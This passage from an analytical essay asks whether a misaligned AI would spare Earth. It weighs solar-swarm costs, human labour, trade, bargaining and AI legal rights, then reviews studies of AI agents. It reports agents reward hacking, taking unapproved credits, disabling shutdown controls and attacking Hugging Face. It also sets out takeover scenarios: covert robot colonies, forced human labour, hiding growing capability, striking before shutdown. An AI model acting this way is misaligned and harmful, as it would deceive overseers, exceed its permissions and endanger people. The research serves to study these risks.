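A collector casts some shadow on the Earth if it is on a straight line from any part of the Sun's disc to any part of the Earth. The Sun is about 1.4 million kilometres across, so these lines form a beam that narrows from the width of the Sun to the width of the Earth. At Mercury's distance, the beam is still about 860,000 kilometres wide. A hole of that width takes up 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ of the sphere, and its area is over a thousand times the Earth's surface. If the Sun were a single point, the hole would take up the same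 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the sphere, so the Sun's width makes the hole about 30,000 times larger.

Most of the light that passes through the hole misses the Earth. If the AI builds only one layer of collectors, it loses all the light that passes through the hole, which is 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ of the Sun's output. More collectors farther out can catch the light that misses the Earth and reduce the loss towards 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's output, though building them takes material and work. An AI could also cover the hole and light the Earth with mirrors or lamps.

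The gap in the collectors that lets sunlight reach the Earth has to follow the Earth around the Sun. *If Anyone Builds It* points out that this is awkward, because collectors closer to the Sun orbit faster than the Earth does. Collectors at Mercury's distance complete an orbit in 88 days, so they keep overtaking the Earth and blocking that sunlight.

A permanent empty ring around the sphere, wide enough for the beam wherever the Earth is in its orbit, would take up about 0.7 per cent of the sphere. Collectors in ordinary orbits could not keep the ring empty, because every orbit around the Sun either crosses the plane of the Earth's orbit twice per lap or stays in that plane. They would have to hover on the pressure of sunlight instead, which would require them to be thousands of times lighter than the ones in Armstrong and Sandberg's main calculation.

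A simpler method is for each collector to turn edge-on while it crosses the beam. A collector orbiting in the Earth's plane would have to do this for about six and a half hours every 116 days, and others would do it less often. On average, the swarm again loses 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ of its collecting time, and no part of the sphere has to stay empty.

Keeping the beam clear takes steering, but a swarm needs a lot of steering anyway. Project Dyson (2026), a website about how to build one, reports a calculation by a researcher named Lacki that most such swarms would destroy themselves within a few million years without maintenance, as debris from collisions caused more collisions. An AI that wants to keep its swarm must therefore track and steer the collectors whether or not it cares about the Earth, and keeping the beam clear adds one more constraint on their paths.

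### The heat from the collectors

Collectors also give off heat. On Armstrong and Sandberg's assumptions, two thirds of the sunlight never becomes useful energy. If the collectors radiated this energy evenly in all directions, each square metre facing the Sun at the Earth's distance would receive about 900 watts of infrared, compared with 1,361 watts of sunlight today. The useful energy also turns into heat once the AI has used it, and if that happens within the swarm, the total rises to 1,361 watts.

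This means a swarm with no gap might not freeze the Earth, though Soares expects it to. The Earth would absorb nearly all the infrared, whereas it reflects 30 per cent of sunlight, so it could take in about as much heat as it does now. The ground might still get colder, because the air would absorb much of the infrared before it reached the ground. Plants would die in either case, since they cannot grow on infrared. Whether the oceans also froze would depend on where the AI sent its waste heat.

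Leaving a gap in the swarm for sunlight would not be enough to keep the Earth habitable, because the Earth would then receive infrared heat from the swarm on top of its normal sunlight. Balbi and Lingam's formula gives a warming of between 50 and 70°C, which is more than enough to kill nearly everyone. *If Anyone Builds It* also argues that the panels would cook the Earth unless the AI aimed their heat carefully.

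The AI could point the radiators on the Earth's side of the swarm in other directions, or put up a reflective screen with an opening for the Sun. From the Earth, the swarm would look like a disc stretching almost 23 degrees to each side of the Sun. A screen 1.5 million kilometres from the Earth would need a radius of about 630,000 kilometres to cover it. The screen would be huge by our standards and would need constant steering to stay in position. But its area would be only 3 × 10⁻⁵ of the swarm's, so an AI that could build the swarm could presumably build the screen too.

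### What a delay costs

*If Anyone Builds It* gives another reason why an AI might not wait. The expansion of space is speeding up, so some galaxies that a probe could reach if it left today will be out of reach next year.

In *The Edges of Our Universe* (2021), the philosopher Toby Ord calculates that about 20 billion galaxies are close enough for something leaving the Earth at the speed of light to reach them eventually. Each year of delay puts about three of them out of reach for ever and shrinks the reachable volume by about one part in 5 billion (2 × 10⁻¹⁰). A month's delay shrinks it by about 1.7 × 10⁻¹¹, and losing 1 per cent would take about 50 million years. The proportions are nearly the same for any probe that travels at more than 2 per cent of the speed of light. They would change if the expansion of the universe stopped accelerating, which Ord regards as possible but contrary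 to the standard cosmological model.

Ord argues that losing three galaxies a year gives little reason to hurry, because a year's delay is worthwhile if it makes the probes faster, or the project more likely to succeed, by one part in 5 billion. Many small improvements to an AI's plans would meet that standard.

An AI that never leaves the solar system would, by coincidence, lose about the same fraction. The Sun has about 5 billion years left, so an AI that finishes its swarm of solar collectors a year late loses about one part in 5 billion of the energy it could have had.

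Leaving the Earth its sunlight would cause almost no delay to an AI launching probes to other galaxies. Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that launching fusion-powered probes to every galaxy within their range would take six hours of the Sun's output, if each probe carried a 30-gram self-replicating machine. Without the Earth's share of the light, the launches would take about ten microseconds longer. If the machines weighed 500 tonnes, which Armstrong and Sandberg give as an upper limit, the launches would take about 11,400 years, and going without the Earth's share would add less than three minutes.

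An AI that wanted distant galaxies might also start launching probes before it had covered the Sun. With 1 per cent of a full swarm, launching the light probes would take 25 days instead of six hours. The AI could complete the most urgent part of its plan while the Earth still had 99 per cent of its sunlight.

The heat limit could cause a longer delay. Suppose the AI could double its industry every six months on the Earth but only once a year in space. If it left after nine doublings instead of 15, the next six doublings would take six years instead of three. Because of this three-year delay, the AI would lose about 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ of what it could otherwise obtain. If industry grew just as fast in space, the AI would lose nothing by leaving early.

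Moving early would also take little from the Earth. An AI with 10¹⁶ watts could, in principle, lift about 50 billion tonnes a year using 1 per cent of its power. Armstrong and Sandberg's first square kilometre of collectors would weigh about 4,000 tonnes, not counting the factories and launchers on Mercury. The heat limit probably would not hold the AI back, but the time it needed to learn to build in space might.

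All of this assumes an AI that values the distant future as much as the present. If it discounts the future at 5 per cent a year, a month's delay reduces the value of its plan by about 0.4 per cent, which is more than 200 million times the loss from galaxies moving out of reach as the universe expands. The loss could be even larger if a rival might get ahead in that time.

### The prices side by side

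The shares in this table are shares of different totals, so they cannot simply be added up.

| What the AI does | What it gives up | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Supplies 8 billion people with 100 watts each | 800 gigawatts | 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ of the Sun's output |
| Supplies all the energy people use today | 2 × 10¹³ watts | 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ of the Sun's output |
| Keeps the Earth sunlit and catches the light that misses it | 1.7 × 10¹⁷ watts | 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's output |
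| Keeps the Earth sunlit with one layer of collectors | 5 × 10²¹ watts | 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ of the Sun's output |
| Screens the Earth from infrared | 1.2 × 10¹² square kilometres of screen | 3 × 10⁻⁵ of the swarm's area |
| Leaves the Earth's material alone | 6 × 10²⁴ kilograms | 3 × 10⁻⁶ of the Sun's mass |
| Waits a month | Less than one galaxy | 1.7 × 10⁻¹¹ of the reachable galaxies |
| Waits a year | About three galaxies | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the reachable galaxies |

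The Earth's material is a larger share of the resources available to an AI that cannot take the Sun apart, about 0.2 per cent of the mass of all the planets. For an AI that expects to reach other galaxies, everything in the solar system is a tiny part of the total. Ord puts the number of stars within reach at 10²¹ or more, so the shares of its resources given up in sunlight, screens and material all shrink by at least that factor, while the share lost to a delay stays the same. Almost all of the loss from sparing the Earth then comes from any delay it causes.

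The 800 gigawatts often quoted as the power needed to keep humanity alive covers only the energy that human bodies use. Keeping the Earth sunlit takes over 200,000 times as much. This matters if an AI cares a little about people, because the way to keep them alive that uses the least energy does not include keeping the Earth sunlit. Such an AI could move everyone into sealed buildings, feed them artificially and use the rest of the planet for something else.

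An AI that is patient and can build in space would lose little in any of these ways by leaving the Earth habitable, though Yudkowsky argues that it would still need a reason to accept the loss. An AI in a hurry would lose more, and an AI still confined to the Earth would lose the most, because it would have to share land, sunlight and cooling with people.

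## Dependence, trade and resistance as costs

An AI still confined to Earth competes with people for resources, but it also needs their work. People mine its copper, make its chips and mend its power lines. An AI that removed people would lose what they supply and would have to overcome any resistance. Both add to the conversion cost of the resources people now use.

### Who does the repairs

Neyer (2022), in *Questions about "formalizing instrumental goals"*, objects that the agent in Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model knows everything and never needs repairs. He thinks these simplifications matter little on their own but together hide the main danger to a real AI, whose processors, cables, batteries and cooling pumps would wear out. The AI could not replace a broken processor without the operators of its data centre, and they could not get a new one if the factory had closed.

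Such an AI has to identify which parts of the world it depends on. If it overestimates its dependence, it leaves alone some resources it could have used, but if it underestimates it, it may destroy something that keeps it running. Suppose it has 100 units of resources and could gain one more by clearing a town, but would lose all 100 if the town makes a part it needs. Clearing the town is worthwhile only if the chance that the town makes such a part is below about 1 per cent. Neyer concludes that supporting the other agents in its supply chain, including people, may be the AI's safest strategy.

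AI Impacts, a group that studies how AI may develop, argues that an AI that killed everyone early on would probably doom itself too. Power stations need people to run and repair them. The advanced chips that AI uses last about five to seven years, and only a few companies can do each step of making new ones. Engineers learn much of this work on the job, and other organisations have found their knowledge hard to copy.

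An AI might work out how to do all this itself, but it could not be confident of succeeding without practice. An AI running its own chip factory would be much easier to notice than one lying about its goals. It could instead persuade or force the right people to help, but they live all over the world, so this is harder than winning over a small group. AI Impacts adds that the argument applies only to an AI with long-term goals. An AI without them has less reason to protect its future, but also less reason to seize resources.

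A reader replied that this overlooks obvious partial solutions, and that the interesting question is how long an AI would need people. It could switch off most of the world's chips and keep them as spares. If it can manage with a tenth of the world's chips at a time, and chips last six years in use and do not deteriorate in storage, it has 60 years to learn to make more. Electricity is a more urgent problem because coal and gas plants stop when nobody delivers fuel, though solar panels can work for decades. The short life of chips therefore protects people less than it seems to.

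An AI could also misjudge its own abilities, in which case its dependence on people might not protect them. Aaro Salosensaari, commenting on Neyer's essay, points out that an AI might believe it could run a chip factory better than the present economy does, act on this belief and wreck the economy when it failed.

### Replacing people, or forcing them to work

The AI researcher Richard Ngo replied that Neyer's argument is a good one against suddenly killing everyone, but not against gradually automating their work. Automation happens by default as machines get cheaper. It also reduces people's power over the future, which benefits an AI whose goals conflict with theirs.

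Another commenter, Donald Hobson, describes how an AI might do this in secret. It earns money by selling computer games, poses as the remote-working chief executive of a small robotics company, and starts a colony of self-copying robots in an isolated place. It wants everyone dead only once the robots can manage without people. Hobson says the robots could take ten times as long as people over each job, provided they were reliable and could build more robots. A patient AI could accept the delay, since by Ord's figures waiting even a century would reduce the number of galaxies it could reach by only about one part in 50 million.

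Neyer doubts that robots would be worth the trouble, because people grow from dirt, water and sunlight, repair themselves, use little power and can do almost any physical job. When he worked on data centre reliability at Google, he found it very hard to get a robot to plug optical cables back in reliably. Hobson answers that people take years to train, need shielding from radiation and eat food from plants, which he says capture sunlight about a tenth as efficiently as solar panels.

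Neyer also argues that an AI would hesitate to copy itself, because a damaged copy might become a rival. Hobson objects that this is inconsistent with Neyer's claim that other agents are useful enough for the AI to help people whose goals differ completely from its own. If they are that useful, Hobson argues, it is odd that an exact copy would be too dangerous to make.

Neyer accepts that gradual replacement is a real possibility and suggests a warning sign. A sealed data centre that repaired itself and needed nothing from outside but discarded electronics would show that an AI could soon do without people. In 2022 he thought this was a long way off.

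Until then, an AI that needs people's labour does not have to treat them well. Ngo points out that many rulers have got cheap labour through slavery. Whether an AI gains more from forced labour than from paid labour depends on how much it spends on keeping control. Suppose a paid worker produces 30 units and receives 10, so the AI gains 20. A forced worker produces 25 but needs 3 units of food and 5 of guarding, so the AI gains 17. If automated surveillance cuts the guarding from 5 units to 1, the AI gains 21 from forced labour, which is more than the 20 it gains from paid labour.

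Neyer agrees that this is a danger, but he thinks an AI would first need a single world government, because any country that stayed free could attack its hardware. This is a reason for an AI to seek political control early, while it still needs workers, so its dependence on people may keep them alive but not free.

### What trade protects

An AI could also buy what it needs from people. J. Storrs Hall, who wrote about nanotechnology and machine ethics, and the AI researcher Mark Waser hoped that the benefits of trade and cooperation would lead intelligent machines to behave well. Neyer quotes Waser's claim that "ethics is actually an attractor in the space of intelligent behavior".

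The economic case for this hope rests on *comparative advantage*, the principle that two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at making everything. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, Yudkowsky illustrates it with two imaginary countries that each want 30 hot dogs and 30 buns.

| | Freedonia | Sylvania |
|---|---|---|
| Time to make 10 hot dogs | 6 hours | 10 hours |
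| Time to make 15 buns | 4 hours | 10 hours |
| Total time without trade | 26 hours | 50 hours |
| Total time with trade | 25 hours | 45 hours |

Freedonia makes both hot dogs and buns faster than Sylvania, but in the time it takes to make 10 hot dogs it could make 22.5 buns. Sylvania gives up only 15 buns to make 10 hot dogs. If Freedonia makes extra buns and trades 30 of them for 15 Sylvanian hot dogs, Freedonia saves an hour of work and Sylvania saves five.

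Freedonia could also seize Sylvania's farmland. Suppose this would take the equivalent of two hours' work, and that with the land Freedonia could make its own hot dogs and buns in 20 hours. It would then need 22 hours in total, compared with 25 if it traded. Trading with the Sylvanians is useful to Freedonia, but taking their land would save it more work.

Comparative advantage means there are prices at which both sides gain from a trade, but the weaker side may still earn too little to live on. Yudkowsky notes that horses went to glue factories after cars arrived, because it is not always profitable to give a horse enough hay to live on. He also notes that, to Europeans, the labour of Native Americans was not necessarily worth more than their land.

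Hobson's figure for plants gives a rough idea of the problem. A person needs about 2.4 kilowatt-hours of food a day. If crops are a tenth as efficient as solar panels, panels on the same land would supply 24 kilowatt-hours. If a robot can do a day's human work with 8 kilowatt-hours, the land that feeds one worker could power three robots. The AI would pay the worker no more than it costs to run one robot, a third of what the worker's land could produce. This leaves out the cost of building the robots and panels, which might protect the worker for some time.

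Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, expect trade between people and AI to last longer than many people think. Even if AI becomes better than people at every task, its labour may be so valuable that it gains more by leaving the less valuable tasks to people. This is a good argument as long as something other than land and energy limits how much work the AI can do. For example, if chips are scarce, an AI may prefer to use them for research and hire people to lay cables. Once it can turn people's land and energy into more chips and robots, it can do both jobs itself.

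Benson-Tilsen and Soares answer Hall and Waser with a more general argument that an agent trades only if no other plan scores higher. According to Neyer's summary, they conclude that competition would probably replace cooperation as the AI became more powerful.

### Settling instead of fighting

Taking people's land would also use up resources, because people would resist. Suppose an AI and humanity are competing for 100 units of resources. The AI has a 90 per cent chance of winning everything in a war, but the war would use up 10 units of the AI's resources and 5 of people's. The AI can therefore expect 80 units from a war (90 minus 10), and people can expect 5 (10 minus 5). Both sides would do better than this by agreeing that people keep between 5 and 20 units.

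Matthew Barnett, of the AI start-up Mechanize, argues on these grounds that a misaligned AI is more likely to negotiate with people than to fight them, though he does not think this is guaranteed. His argument assumes only that war is expensive, not that the AI cares about people.

A settlement better than war may still be much worse for people than the present. People now control nearly all of the 100 units, and in this example they can keep at most 20. That limit depends on how well the AI would do in a war. If it were certain to win and would lose only 1 unit by fighting, it would leave people no more than 1. People could raise the limit by threatening to destroy things the AI wants, but an AI strong enough to win a war might have spread its hardware too widely for the threat to have much effect.

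One unit in a hundred may not be enough to live on. Even if everyone lived as densely as people in Bangladesh, at about 1,300 per square kilometre, 8 billion people would take up about 4 per cent of the world's land, and farming now uses about a third of the world's land. Better technology could reduce what people need, but the AI might make its offer before that technology was in place. It would also be reluctant to give up land and energy while building its first industry, because it could use them to grow faster.

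### Why bargains fail

Political scientists have long asked why rational opponents go to war when a settlement would spare both the losses from fighting. One answer is that they disagree about who would win. If people think the AI in the example has only a 50 per cent chance of winning, they expect 45 units from a war and will refuse any settlement that gives them less, but the AI will not leave them more than 20. The AI could show them how strong it is, but a convincing demonstration might do serious damage or reveal a method of attack that people could then block.

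Even when both sides know the odds, they may be unable to trust each other's promises. Suppose the AI has a 50 per cent chance of winning a war today and a 90 per cent chance next year. It could promise people 50 units permanently, which is better for both sides than fighting today. But next year it could demand a new agreement that left people at most 20. People who foresee this may do better to fight now, while they can still expect 45. The AI therefore has a reason to hide how fast it is improving, which makes it harder to agree about who would win.

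Barnett sees no good reason to expect these problems between people and AI. That is hard to accept when an AI's abilities are still growing, because keeping a promise may benefit the AI this year but not next year. A device that destroyed the AI's hardware if it broke its promise would make the promise more credible, but only until the AI learned to disable the device.

### Legal rights for AI

Salib and Goldstein, a law professor and a philosopher, think the law could make peace more attractive. They focus on AI systems of moderate power, because people can switch off weaker systems, and much stronger ones may need nothing from people and face no threat from them.

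Under present law, an AI is its owner's property. If its goals overlap with the owner's by 40 per cent, the owner will want to replace it with one whose goals overlap by 80 per cent. An AI that expects this has a reason to attack first, and people who expect an attack have a reason to shut it down. Salib and Goldstein represent the situation with these payoffs:

| | People attack | People hold back |
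|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, people 0 |
| AI holds back | AI 0, people 5,000 | 3,000 each |

This is a *prisoner's dilemma*. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, but both would do better if neither attacked than if both did. Threatening to punish the AI does not deter it, because it already expects people to shut it down.

A legal right not to be deleted might help, but Salib and Goldstein find that whether it does depends too much on the exact payoffs. Suppose people respect the right but still make the AI work for them. The AI has to get more than 1,000 from obeying, or it will attack. People have to keep more than 3,000, or they would do better to leave the AI alone, and it could then gain by attacking them. There is enough to meet both conditions if a one-sided attack is worth 5,000, but not if it is worth 3,999.

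They propose instead that AIs should be able to own property, make contracts and sue, as companies can. A contract not to go to war would be useless, since after a successful attack there might be no court left to enforce it. But courts could enforce small contracts, such as one in which an AI designs a vaccine in return for computing power to use as it likes. In the model, each such trade is worth 3 to each side, so after 1,667 trades each side has gained 5,001, more than it could get from an attack.

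Barnett (2024) shared an earlier version of the paper in a post, *AI Rights for Human Safety*, and wrote that the paper matched many of his own thoughts about how to govern AI.

The calculation leaves out discounting. Salib and Goldstein say including it would generally just mean more trades were necessary, but this is true only if discounting is mild or trades are frequent. For an agent that discounts the future at 5 per cent a year, one trade a day has a present value of about 22,000. One trade a week is worth only about 3,200, however long trading continues, so attacking for 5,000 is still better.

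Even when trade is worth more than an attack, each side does better to attack if it expects the other to attack. If peaceful trade is worth 5,100 in total, a 10 per cent chance that the other side will attack is enough to make attacking better, but if it is worth 10,000, the chance has to be above 83 per cent. Contract rights can therefore make peace possible but not certain, and they work best when the gains from trade are very large.

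The model also assumes that trade can continue indefinitely and that an attacker's total is 5,000 regardless of how much it has already earned. In practice, an AI would keep its earlier earnings and compare the value of an attack with the value of the remaining trade. If it expected machines to replace people eventually, attacking would become worthwhile once fewer than 1,667 trades were left. People who expected this would have a reason to attack sooner.

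Two other proposals try to make such an agreement last. *Against Coercion* (2026) would give AIs permanent ownership of their weights (the numbers that store what a model has learned) and of the computing power they need. It argues that the AIs would stay loyal because the agreement would also protect them from each other. But AIs that want this protection might be able to get it through an agreement among themselves that leaves people out.

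*AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) responds to the worry that AI rights would prevent people from shutting down a dangerous system. It argues that an off-switch would be at least as safe and practical with rights as without them, and that rights may be necessary for negotiation that would keep the switch in place. This argument is weaker once an AI can disable the switch, because the AI then has less to gain from negotiating.

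### How the costs change over time

An AI would lose most by removing people while it depends on them, and less as machines take over their work. Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, likewise counts what people supply as part of what an AI would lose by removing them, and says this loss shrinks as AI becomes more capable. The next table illustrates this for an indifferent AI, using invented figures. Each figure is a percentage of what the AI could expect to obtain if it left people alone.

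| Stage | Supplies lost | Cost of fighting | Land, energy and safety gained | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People do essential work at every step | 90 | 10 | 10 | −90 |
| Machines do most of the steps | 60 | 8 | 10 | −58 |
| Machines do every step, but less well | 5 | 5 | 10 | 0 |
| Machines do every step as well as people | 0 | 1 | 10 | 9 |
| Most industry is in space | 0 | 0.0001 | 0.001 | 0.0009 |

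The loss of supplies stays large until late in automation and then drops quickly. If making a chip takes 20 steps and machines can do 19 of them, the AI still cannot make chips without people, but it needs only those who do the remaining step and the people who support them. Most of humanity could therefore lose the protection of being needed well before the AI became self-sufficient.

The most dangerous time is probably after AI can manage without people but before it has much industry in space. During that time, it no longer needs people's work, and their land and energy are still a large share of what it can reach. Once most of its industry is in space, it gains so little by removing people that the faint preference Christiano describes could be enough to stop it.

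This assumes that the AI can wait. Suppose it needs three years to build robots that could replace people, and each year there is a 30 per cent chance that its developers will shut it down or replace it. Its chance of lasting three years is 34 per cent. If attacking immediately would give it a 40 per cent chance of survival, it does better to attack, even though it still depends on people. If the yearly risk of shutdown or replacement were 10 per cent, its chance of lasting three years would be 73 per cent, and it would do better to wait.

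An AI that still needed human workers could seize power and keep them working instead of killing everyone. Any deaths that followed could come years after the takeover.

Legal rights would give an AI less reason to hurry, as long as it expected people to respect those rights. But the right to own property would let it save its earnings and buy the robots and chip factories that would end its dependence on people.

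## What experiments and incidents with present AI agents show

The arguments so far depend on the assumption that an AI weighs an action's drawbacks against its benefits. Today's AI agents are language models that can run commands, edit files and use other software, and researchers can observe how they go about getting a score. The drawbacks these agents face are mostly extra steps, time and the risk of failing a task, because they don't mine ore or build robots.

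*Reward hacking* is getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. Reward hacking is older than language models. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) describes a program from 1998 that was supposed to learn to land aircraft. It got a perfect score by creating a force so large that the simulator recorded it as zero. Later, researchers who trained language models to score well on a learned model of human ratings found that the scores could keep rising after the answers had started getting worse.

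### When the honest route gets harder

If agents favour outcomes that take less effort, they should take more shortcuts when honest work requires more effort. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested this on 13 models, all released by the end of 2025. The tasks resemble ordinary technical work, such as cleaning data or making a program faster, and each has a standard and a hard version. The hard version has more data, more distractions and tighter limits, but the same shortcuts. Agents that succeeded honestly took a median of 12 actions on the standard tasks and 23 on the hard ones.

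| Model | Shortcuts on standard tasks (%) | Shortcuts on hard tasks (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0 | 1.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.6 | 3.9 |
| GPT-4o | 0.9 | 4.1 |
| o3 | 11.8 | 19.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9 | 22.3 |

The rate rose for all 13 models, although some of the smaller rises could individually be due to chance. In one task, an agent running on OpenAI's o3 had to find certain entries in a large log, which takes about eight actions. It instead found a file that already contained the answers and copied them, which took two actions. Another agent considered changing how a program's speed was measured, and reasoned that this was "simpler and more reliable than rewriting the algorithm". Such reasoning is only moderately good evidence of motive, because what a model writes does not always match what drives its behaviour.

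"Harder" also combines two things here: more work and a greater chance that the agent will run out of time and fail. An optimiser would respond to both, so the experiment doesn't show how much weight the agents give to effort alone. *BAITBENCH* (2026), which planted shortcuts in machine learning tasks, has the same ambiguity. Judges classed 70.7 per cent of the solutions as reward hacking when the dataset had 100 rows, but 47.9 per cent when it had 100,000. The proposed explanation is that more data makes an honest pattern easier to learn. That would make honest work more likely to succeed, but not necessarily less laborious.

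Training affected how often models took shortcuts more than task difficulty did. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero share a base model and differ only in their later training, which for R1-Zero was reinforcement learning. On the same standard tasks, R1-Zero took shortcuts 13.3 percentage points more often than V3. Moving from the standard to the hard versions raised no model's rate by more than 8.4 points. Two agents can therefore behave very differently on equally difficult tasks, as one would expect if they had learned to count different things as success.

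### When the shortcut gets harder

*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) varied how hard it was to cheat. Five models played the word-guessing game Wordle on a computer that also held a file with the answer. At the easiest of six levels, the instructions told the agent where the file was. At the hardest, the file was encrypted and buried among many folders. Each model played 30 times at each level, and the agents read the file less often the better it was hidden. Two of the models read it every time at the easiest level and never at any other.

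This comes close to varying how hard a resource is to get while holding its benefit fixed, since the answer is equally useful wherever the file is. But the results don't show whether an agent that didn't read the file decided that the search was too much trouble, searched and failed, or never thought of looking. At the easiest level, an agent might also have taken the mention of the file as permission to read it.

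In another test, three models played ten games in a row and remembered the earlier ones. Once an agent had read the answer file, it almost always did so again. An entry cost would produce this pattern, because finding the file takes exploration the first time and very little after that. However, language models also tend to continue patterns they have started, which would produce the same result.

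Zhong and colleagues gave agents coding tasks with tests that they could pass only by cheating. They altered the tests in existing tasks to contradict the written instructions, and told the agents to follow the instructions. OpenAI's GPT-5 cheated on 76 per cent of one set of 349 tasks, and on 54 per cent of another set in which the tests also contradicted each other.

Zhong and colleagues found more cheating on tasks that had been easier before they were made impossible, which seems to conflict with Thaman's result. But an impossible task has no honest solution, so its original difficulty can affect only how hard it is to cheat. Zhong and colleagues suggest that an agent may need to understand a complicated program even to cheat on it. If so, both results fit an agent that compares cheating with solving the task honestly and does whichever is easier. This explanation came after the results,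 though, and it could account for more cheating on either hard or easy tasks, so it needs to be tested with a prediction made in advance.

Other changes had larger effects without making the shortcut harder. When agents could stop and report that a task needed human attention, GPT-5's cheating fell from 54 to 9 per cent and o3's from 49 to 12, though Claude Opus 4.1's changed much less. On a set of shorter coding problems, stricter instructions cut GPT-5's rate from 92 per cent to 1. Under the looser instructions, the agent may have thought the goal was to pass the tests. If so, its goal came partly from the prompt, whereas in the formal models an agent has one fixed goal.

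These studies support the argument that an optimiser tends to produce the easiest outcome that satisfies its objective, at least when "easiest" means taking the fewest steps in a computer task. They are weaker evidence about resources, because an agent that copies an answer has not gathered anything it could use elsewhere.

### Do agents take resources nobody offered them?

*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) gave ten models seven tasks that a remote office worker might do. In one, a team is about to run out of money for cloud computing, and the agent can either ask for more or move credits from another team without approval. In another, the agent can run a job on an account with more computing power than its own. Other tasks offer shortcuts such as disabling a shutdown control.

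The agents took a shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1 per cent, and two Gemini models accounted for two thirds of these cases. Blocking the official route had the largest effect, adding 33 cases in 210 runs, or 15.7 percentage points. Judging by the totals, agents still did not take the shortcut in at least 70 per cent of runs where the route was blocked. Telling them that success was critical had no comparable effect.

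These agents took what they needed to finish a task, which is some evidence of instrumental behaviour but not of a general tendency to acquire resources. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues also varied whether the shortcut was useful, but not how much effort or resources the agent would need to take it.

*SysAdmin* (2026) looked for power-seeking more broadly, with resource acquisition as one category, and an AI judge flagged only 1.82 per cent of cases. Human checkers accepted 40 of the judge's flags and rejected 11, so the true rate may be lower. The judge could recognise the behaviour, since it flagged all 40 runs in which a model was instructed to seek power.

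Tests in which the model only has to write give higher figures. One such test, InstrumentalEval, has 76 prompts on topics such as a model evading shutdown or copying itself, and an AI judge scores the answers. Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026), in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, gave it to OLMo-3-7B-Think, a small open model, at 16 points in its training. The share of answers with power-seeking reasoning was 25.0 per cent before reinforcement learning, rose to 46.1 per cent early in that stage, and fell to 11.8 per cent by the end. A second judge agreed with the first on 69 per cent of answers on average and only 55 per cent at the peak, so the exact figures are uncertain.

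InstrumentalEval shows that a single model's apparent interest in power can change about fourfold during training, and that more training does not always increase it. The evaluation involves no transfer of resources, so it cannot show what an agent would give up to get them.

In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) put agents on a simulated grid without telling them to survive. Moving used two units of energy, staying put used one, and an agent with no energy died. The agents could gather energy, share it, or kill a neighbour and take its energy.

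In the harshest test, two agents stood side by side with 20 units of energy each, and there was no other energy to collect. GPT-4o attacked in 83.3 per cent of trials and two Gemini models in 50 per cent, while the other five models never attacked. These percentages are all multiples of one sixth, which suggests that each model had six trials and that GPT-4o probably attacked in five of them. When the prompt described the situation as a game, GPT-4o's attack rate fell to 16.7 per cent, or one in six. The amount of energy was the same, so the attacks depended heavily on how GPT-4o understood the situation.

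When energy was plentiful, GPT-4.1-mini agents stopped exploring once they had enough, whereas GPT-4o agents kept moving even though moving used twice as much energy. This resembles the difference between a target that a limited amount can satisfy and one for which more is always useful, but it could equally be a habit of the model unrelated to any target.

Masumori and Ikegami also told agents to fetch treasure, either along a safe path or through poison that could kill them. Only the risk differed. Three models complied every time on the safe path but a third of the time on the poisoned one, while three others complied every time on both. Some models therefore respond to a large difference in risk. But because the agents were ordered to fetch the treasure, the test measures how far they obey in danger, not what they would take for themselves.

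### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The most detailed outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying the records.

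OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them managed to communicate, and about 700 of those joined the attack. Many had tasks that were impossible by mistake, so they were in much the same position as the agents in *ImpossibleBench*. METR concluded that they were mainly trying to understand how the scoring worked, rather than to steal the answers. They went ahead even though they recognised that the attack was outside their assigned tasks.

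The agents did not need to do any of this to get their score. Within hours they had worked out how to produce answers that would have passed. They did not use that method because they believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained the answers. As METR understands it, OpenAI had no such check in place. This mistaken belief led the agents to spend days on a far more laborious and harmful route. Predicting what an agent will do therefore requires knowing what it believes each route would take, as well as which route is actually easiest.

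Some agents joined experiments that put their own tasks at risk to get information for the group. Some believed they had already spoiled their own chances of succeeding, so they had little to lose by helping. They may also have hoped that the group would find a solution they could use. It is hard to tell from their behaviour whether each agent was pursuing its own score, the group's success, or something less definite.

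METR had no comparison group and had to leave much of the reading to AI tools that it describes as often unreliable. Most of the tens of thousands of agents that OpenAI launched never joined the message board that METR studied. The incident shows that some agents will seek access they were not given to improve a score, but it does not measure how often they do so or what they would spend on energy or materials.

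### The missing experiment

None of these studies tests how an agent behaves when the cost of taking an unrequested resource varies in steps, the benefit stays fixed, and the agent knows both. Such an experiment could be quite simple.

Suppose an agent runs a simulated computing service and scores one point for every job it completes. Each job uses one credit, and there are always more jobs waiting. The agent has 200 credits and can open an account, X, that holds another 100. The experimenters set a fee of 0 to 150 credits for opening X and tell the agent what it is. Opening X takes a single command whatever the fee, so the agent cannot fail to find it. An agent that maximises completed jobs opens X at a fee of 95 credits but not at 105.

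The experimenters could then add a much richer account, Y, with 10,000 credits and a fee of 5. This would test the claim that an AI with access to asteroids would not bother with the Earth.

| What is available | An agent that uses everything with a positive net yield | An agent that uses only the best source |
|---|---|---|
| X at a fee of 50 | Opens X | Opens X |
| X at a fee of 105 | Leaves X | Leaves X |
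| X at a fee of 50, Y at a fee of 5 | Opens both | Opens only Y |

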